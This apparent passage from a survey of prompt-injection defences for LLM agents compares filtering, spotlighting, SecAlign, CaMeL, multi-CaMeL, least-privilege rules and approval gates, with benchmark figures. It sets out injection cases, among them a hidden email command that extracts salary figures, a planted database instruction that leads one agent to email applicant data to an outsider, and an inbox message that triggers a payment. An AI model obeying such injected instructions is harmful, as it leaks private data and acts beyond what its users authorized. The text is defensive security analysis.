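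Layered filters have a similar weakness. In data from a 2024 hacking competition, system instructions combined with two output filters cut the attack success rate from about 90% to 15–25%. Cleaning the input can stop attacks that disguise their text, but not those that present a forbidden request as part of a legitimate task.

### Marking untrusted text and ranking instructions

Confusion between instructions and data needs other remedies, because a command inside a document may be correctly spelled and clear. Spotlighting marks or encodes untrusted text so that the model can recognize where it came from. Sandwiching repeats the user's task after the document. Both need only a few extra tokens.

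Marking the data worked well for GPT-4 in Zverev and colleagues' experiment, but the requests hidden in that data were harmless questions. Marking has done much worse against injections meant to make agents act. AgentDojo, a common test, gives agents 97 office, banking, messaging and travel tasks and hides commands in the results their tools return. *AgentSys* (2026) found that attacks on GPT-4o-mini in this test succeeded 30.7% of the time without a defence, and that spotlighting, a form of marking, barely lowered that rate. On another benchmark with more open-ended tasks, *Kairos* (2026) reports that defences in the prompt lowered an attack success rate of 37.8% by at most 10.2 percentage points.

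*Policy-Backed Selective Regeneration under Tainted Inter-Agent Communication* (2026) found no benefit from spotlighting, as nearly every attack succeeded with or without it. But the agent completed only 9 of 120 harmless tasks securely in either case, so this result provides little evidence about how spotlighting would affect a system that works.

Developers can also train a model to rank its sources, so that a command from the user outranks anything in a web page. SecAlign does this with preference training, which rewards the model for following the real task and ignoring the injected one. *AgentDyn* (2026) tested Meta's version of SecAlign. Attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time on AgentDojo, but more than four times as often on AgentDyn's own tasks, which require an agent to adjust its plan as it goes. The share of tasks the model completed under attack was also lower, at 53.4% on AgentDyn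 compared with about 80% on AgentDojo. That is partly because AgentDyn's tasks are harder, but the training evidently protected the model less well there.

Some newer models resist common injections without added defences. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested 949 attack cases and found success rates of 36.1% against GPT-4.1, 1.5% against Claude Fable 5 and 0% against GPT-5.5. They warn that the 0% rate may reflect the attacks in the benchmark, since adaptive attackers have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. Marking and ranking both still leave the model to decide whether to follow an injected instruction.

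### Designs that assume the model will be confused

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) starts from the stricter rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, the system must make it impossible for that text to trigger a harmful action. The paper describes six designs that follow this rule to different degrees.

| Design | How it works | What untrusted text can still do |
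|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing to the model's choice, but the agent can do only what is on the list |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads any data | Change the content of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get its own document misclassified |
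| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools; another reads untrusted text but has no tools | Distort what the second model writes |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a program, which then runs on the data | Distort the values that the program handles |
| Context minimization | The system removes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the reply through the data the system retrieved |

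CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a program to the dual LLM design. A privileged model sees the user's request and descriptions of the tools, but no untrusted data, and writes the program in a restricted form of Python. The program calls a quarantined model, which can only return text, to read emails or web pages. An interpreter runs the program and records where every value came from. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks these records against the security policy.

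### One email through the design

Suppose a supplier writes to ask when a delivery is due, and the user tells an assistant to reply using recent emails. The details are invented, but Beurer-Kellner and colleagues discuss a similar request. The privileged model writes a program with five steps:

1. Fetch the email that the user selected.
2. Ask the quarantined model what the sender wants to know.
3. Search the user's recent emails for the answer.
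4. Ask the quarantined model to draft a reply.
5. Send the reply to the sender.

The privileged model writes these steps without reading the email. Even if the email contains hidden commands, the policy in this example lets a reply draw only on messages that its recipient has already sent or received.

| What the hidden command asks for | With the fixed program alone | With the policy as well |
|---|---|---|
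| Delete last week's messages | Fails, because no step deletes anything | Fails |
| Send a copy to another address | Fails, because the program sends one reply, to the sender | Fails |
| Include salary figures in the reply | Can succeed: step 2 returns a false question, and step 3 searches for salaries | Fails, because the supplier never received those messages |
| State a false delivery date | Can succeed | Can succeed, if the reply draws only on permitted messages |

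The case in the third row is the most dangerous. The program runs exactly as written, but private data still leaves the company because the attacker controls a value inside an approved step. Preventing this requires a policy as well as a plan. The case in the fourth row remains a problem because the interpreter tracks where the date came from but cannot check whether it is true.

The policy also blocks some honest replies. If the delivery date appears only in a message between two colleagues, the assistant has to stop and ask the user. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider such checks a small burden on a desktop computer but a larger one through a voice interface. A tired user may approve everything, and even a careful one may miss data hidden in invisible characters.

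A fixed program also can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the right steps depend on text that the planner isn't allowed to see. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect this limitation to matter little for email assistants, since untrusted messages should rarely decide what the assistant does.

### What the protection costs

Measured losses have been larger than expected. The table compares agents with and without a defence on AgentDojo, except in the last row, which uses AgentDyn.

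| Defence and model | Attack success rate | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0% | 63.5% → 30.0% |
| AgentSys, GPT-4o-mini | 30.7% → 0.8% | 63.5% → 64.4% |
| Kairos, GPT-4.1 | 47.0% → 2.7% | 82.7% → 85.1% |
| Kairos, open-ended tasks | 37.8% → 1.7% | 53.3% → 51.7% |

*SecureClaw* (2026) reports similar results for CaMeL. None of 629 attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw. These CaMeL results come from developers of rival systems, who had to adapt CaMeL to their own tests. The rival systems interfere little with the agent's work by some measures, but on open-ended tasks, Kairos lowered the share of tasks completed during an attack from 55.5% to 37.1%.

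Peters-Gill and colleagues found that CaMeL lowers the success rate less with stronger models. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving every agent CaMeL lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points over five models, but by 13.4 points for Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. They first had to add a description of the format in which each tool returns its results, because CaMeL's planner writes the code that handles a result before the tool returns it. An ordinary agent can work out the format from the result itself. A developer who omits these descriptions will get worse performance from CaMeL than necessary.

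*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that even restricted Python has features that make it hard to prove where information can flow, and recommends a simpler language built for security.

### When one agent instructs another

The protection can also fail when agents delegate work. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each running CaMeL. One read a database of job applicants, one sent messages, and an orchestrator coordinated them. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary on Slack, but someone had planted a command in the database. The database agent and the orchestrator both treated the data as untrusted. But the orchestrator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as a trusted instruction and emailed the applicants' data to an outsider.

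In the email example, the same thing could happen if the assistant handed its draft to a separate sending agent. To address this, multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data through separate channels, and its interpreter rejects any instruction that contains a tool's output. In the 949-case test, the average attack success rate across five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and 0% with multi-CaMeL. The separate channels lowered the success rate on the maintenance tasks by a further 3.2 points.

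These experiments used no policies on data, so they show that attackers couldn't add new actions but don't rule out misuse of approved ones. Untrusted data can still determine which branch of a program runs, for example if the program pays any invoice that the quarantined model judges genuine.

### Fewer privileges, and a separate decision to act

A simpler system can limit the damage by restricting what the model can do. According to Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns of confusion over true nature of AI prompt injection*, the NCSC advises that a model should have no more privileges than the parties interacting with it. After the assistant reads the supplier's email, it should therefore be able to do only what the supplier could do, which excludes searching the user's mailbox.

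Many companies apply a weaker rule and limit the assistant to what its user may see. Guidance from Amazon's cloud business and the SANS Institute, a security training organization, recommends enforcing this limit when the system retrieves data, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*. That stops employees from using the assistant to read each other's files. It would not stop a leak like EchoLeak if the employee is allowed to read the stolen data. The guidance therefore also recommends blocking every tool call that a rule doesn't explicitly permit, and not combining private data, untrusted text and outside communication in one agent.

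When one agent passes a task to another, the limits on the first must also apply to the second. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a user who asks an assistant to summarize invoices. A message in the inbox requests a payment, and the assistant forwards the request to a finance agent without passing on its own read-only restriction. The finance agent has valid credentials, so the bank's system accepts the payment. Maloyan tested a set of defences that includes a fixed list of permitted tools for each session and labels showing where data came from. The defences lowered the average attack success rate from 53.7% to 12.4% across 847 scenarios.

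Another option is to let the model propose actions but not carry them out. Help Net Security's *When your AI assistant has the keys to production* describes this design for agents that manage computer networks. The model reads logs and drafts a change, and a separate gate that the model can't bypass tests the change against fixed rules. Changes that could affect many systems also need a person's approval, and the gate introduces them in stages so that staff can reverse them.

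In the email example, the assistant would save a draft and the user would press "send". This prevents silent deletions and unwanted messages, but it takes some of the user's time. Approval works less well when a harmful proposal looks reasonable. An attacker who falsifies the logs can lead the model to propose a change that fits those logs and passes every rule, and a person who checks the change against the same logs may approve it. A gate can also be too strict, and *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026) recommends limits on excessive blocking as well as on unsafe actions.
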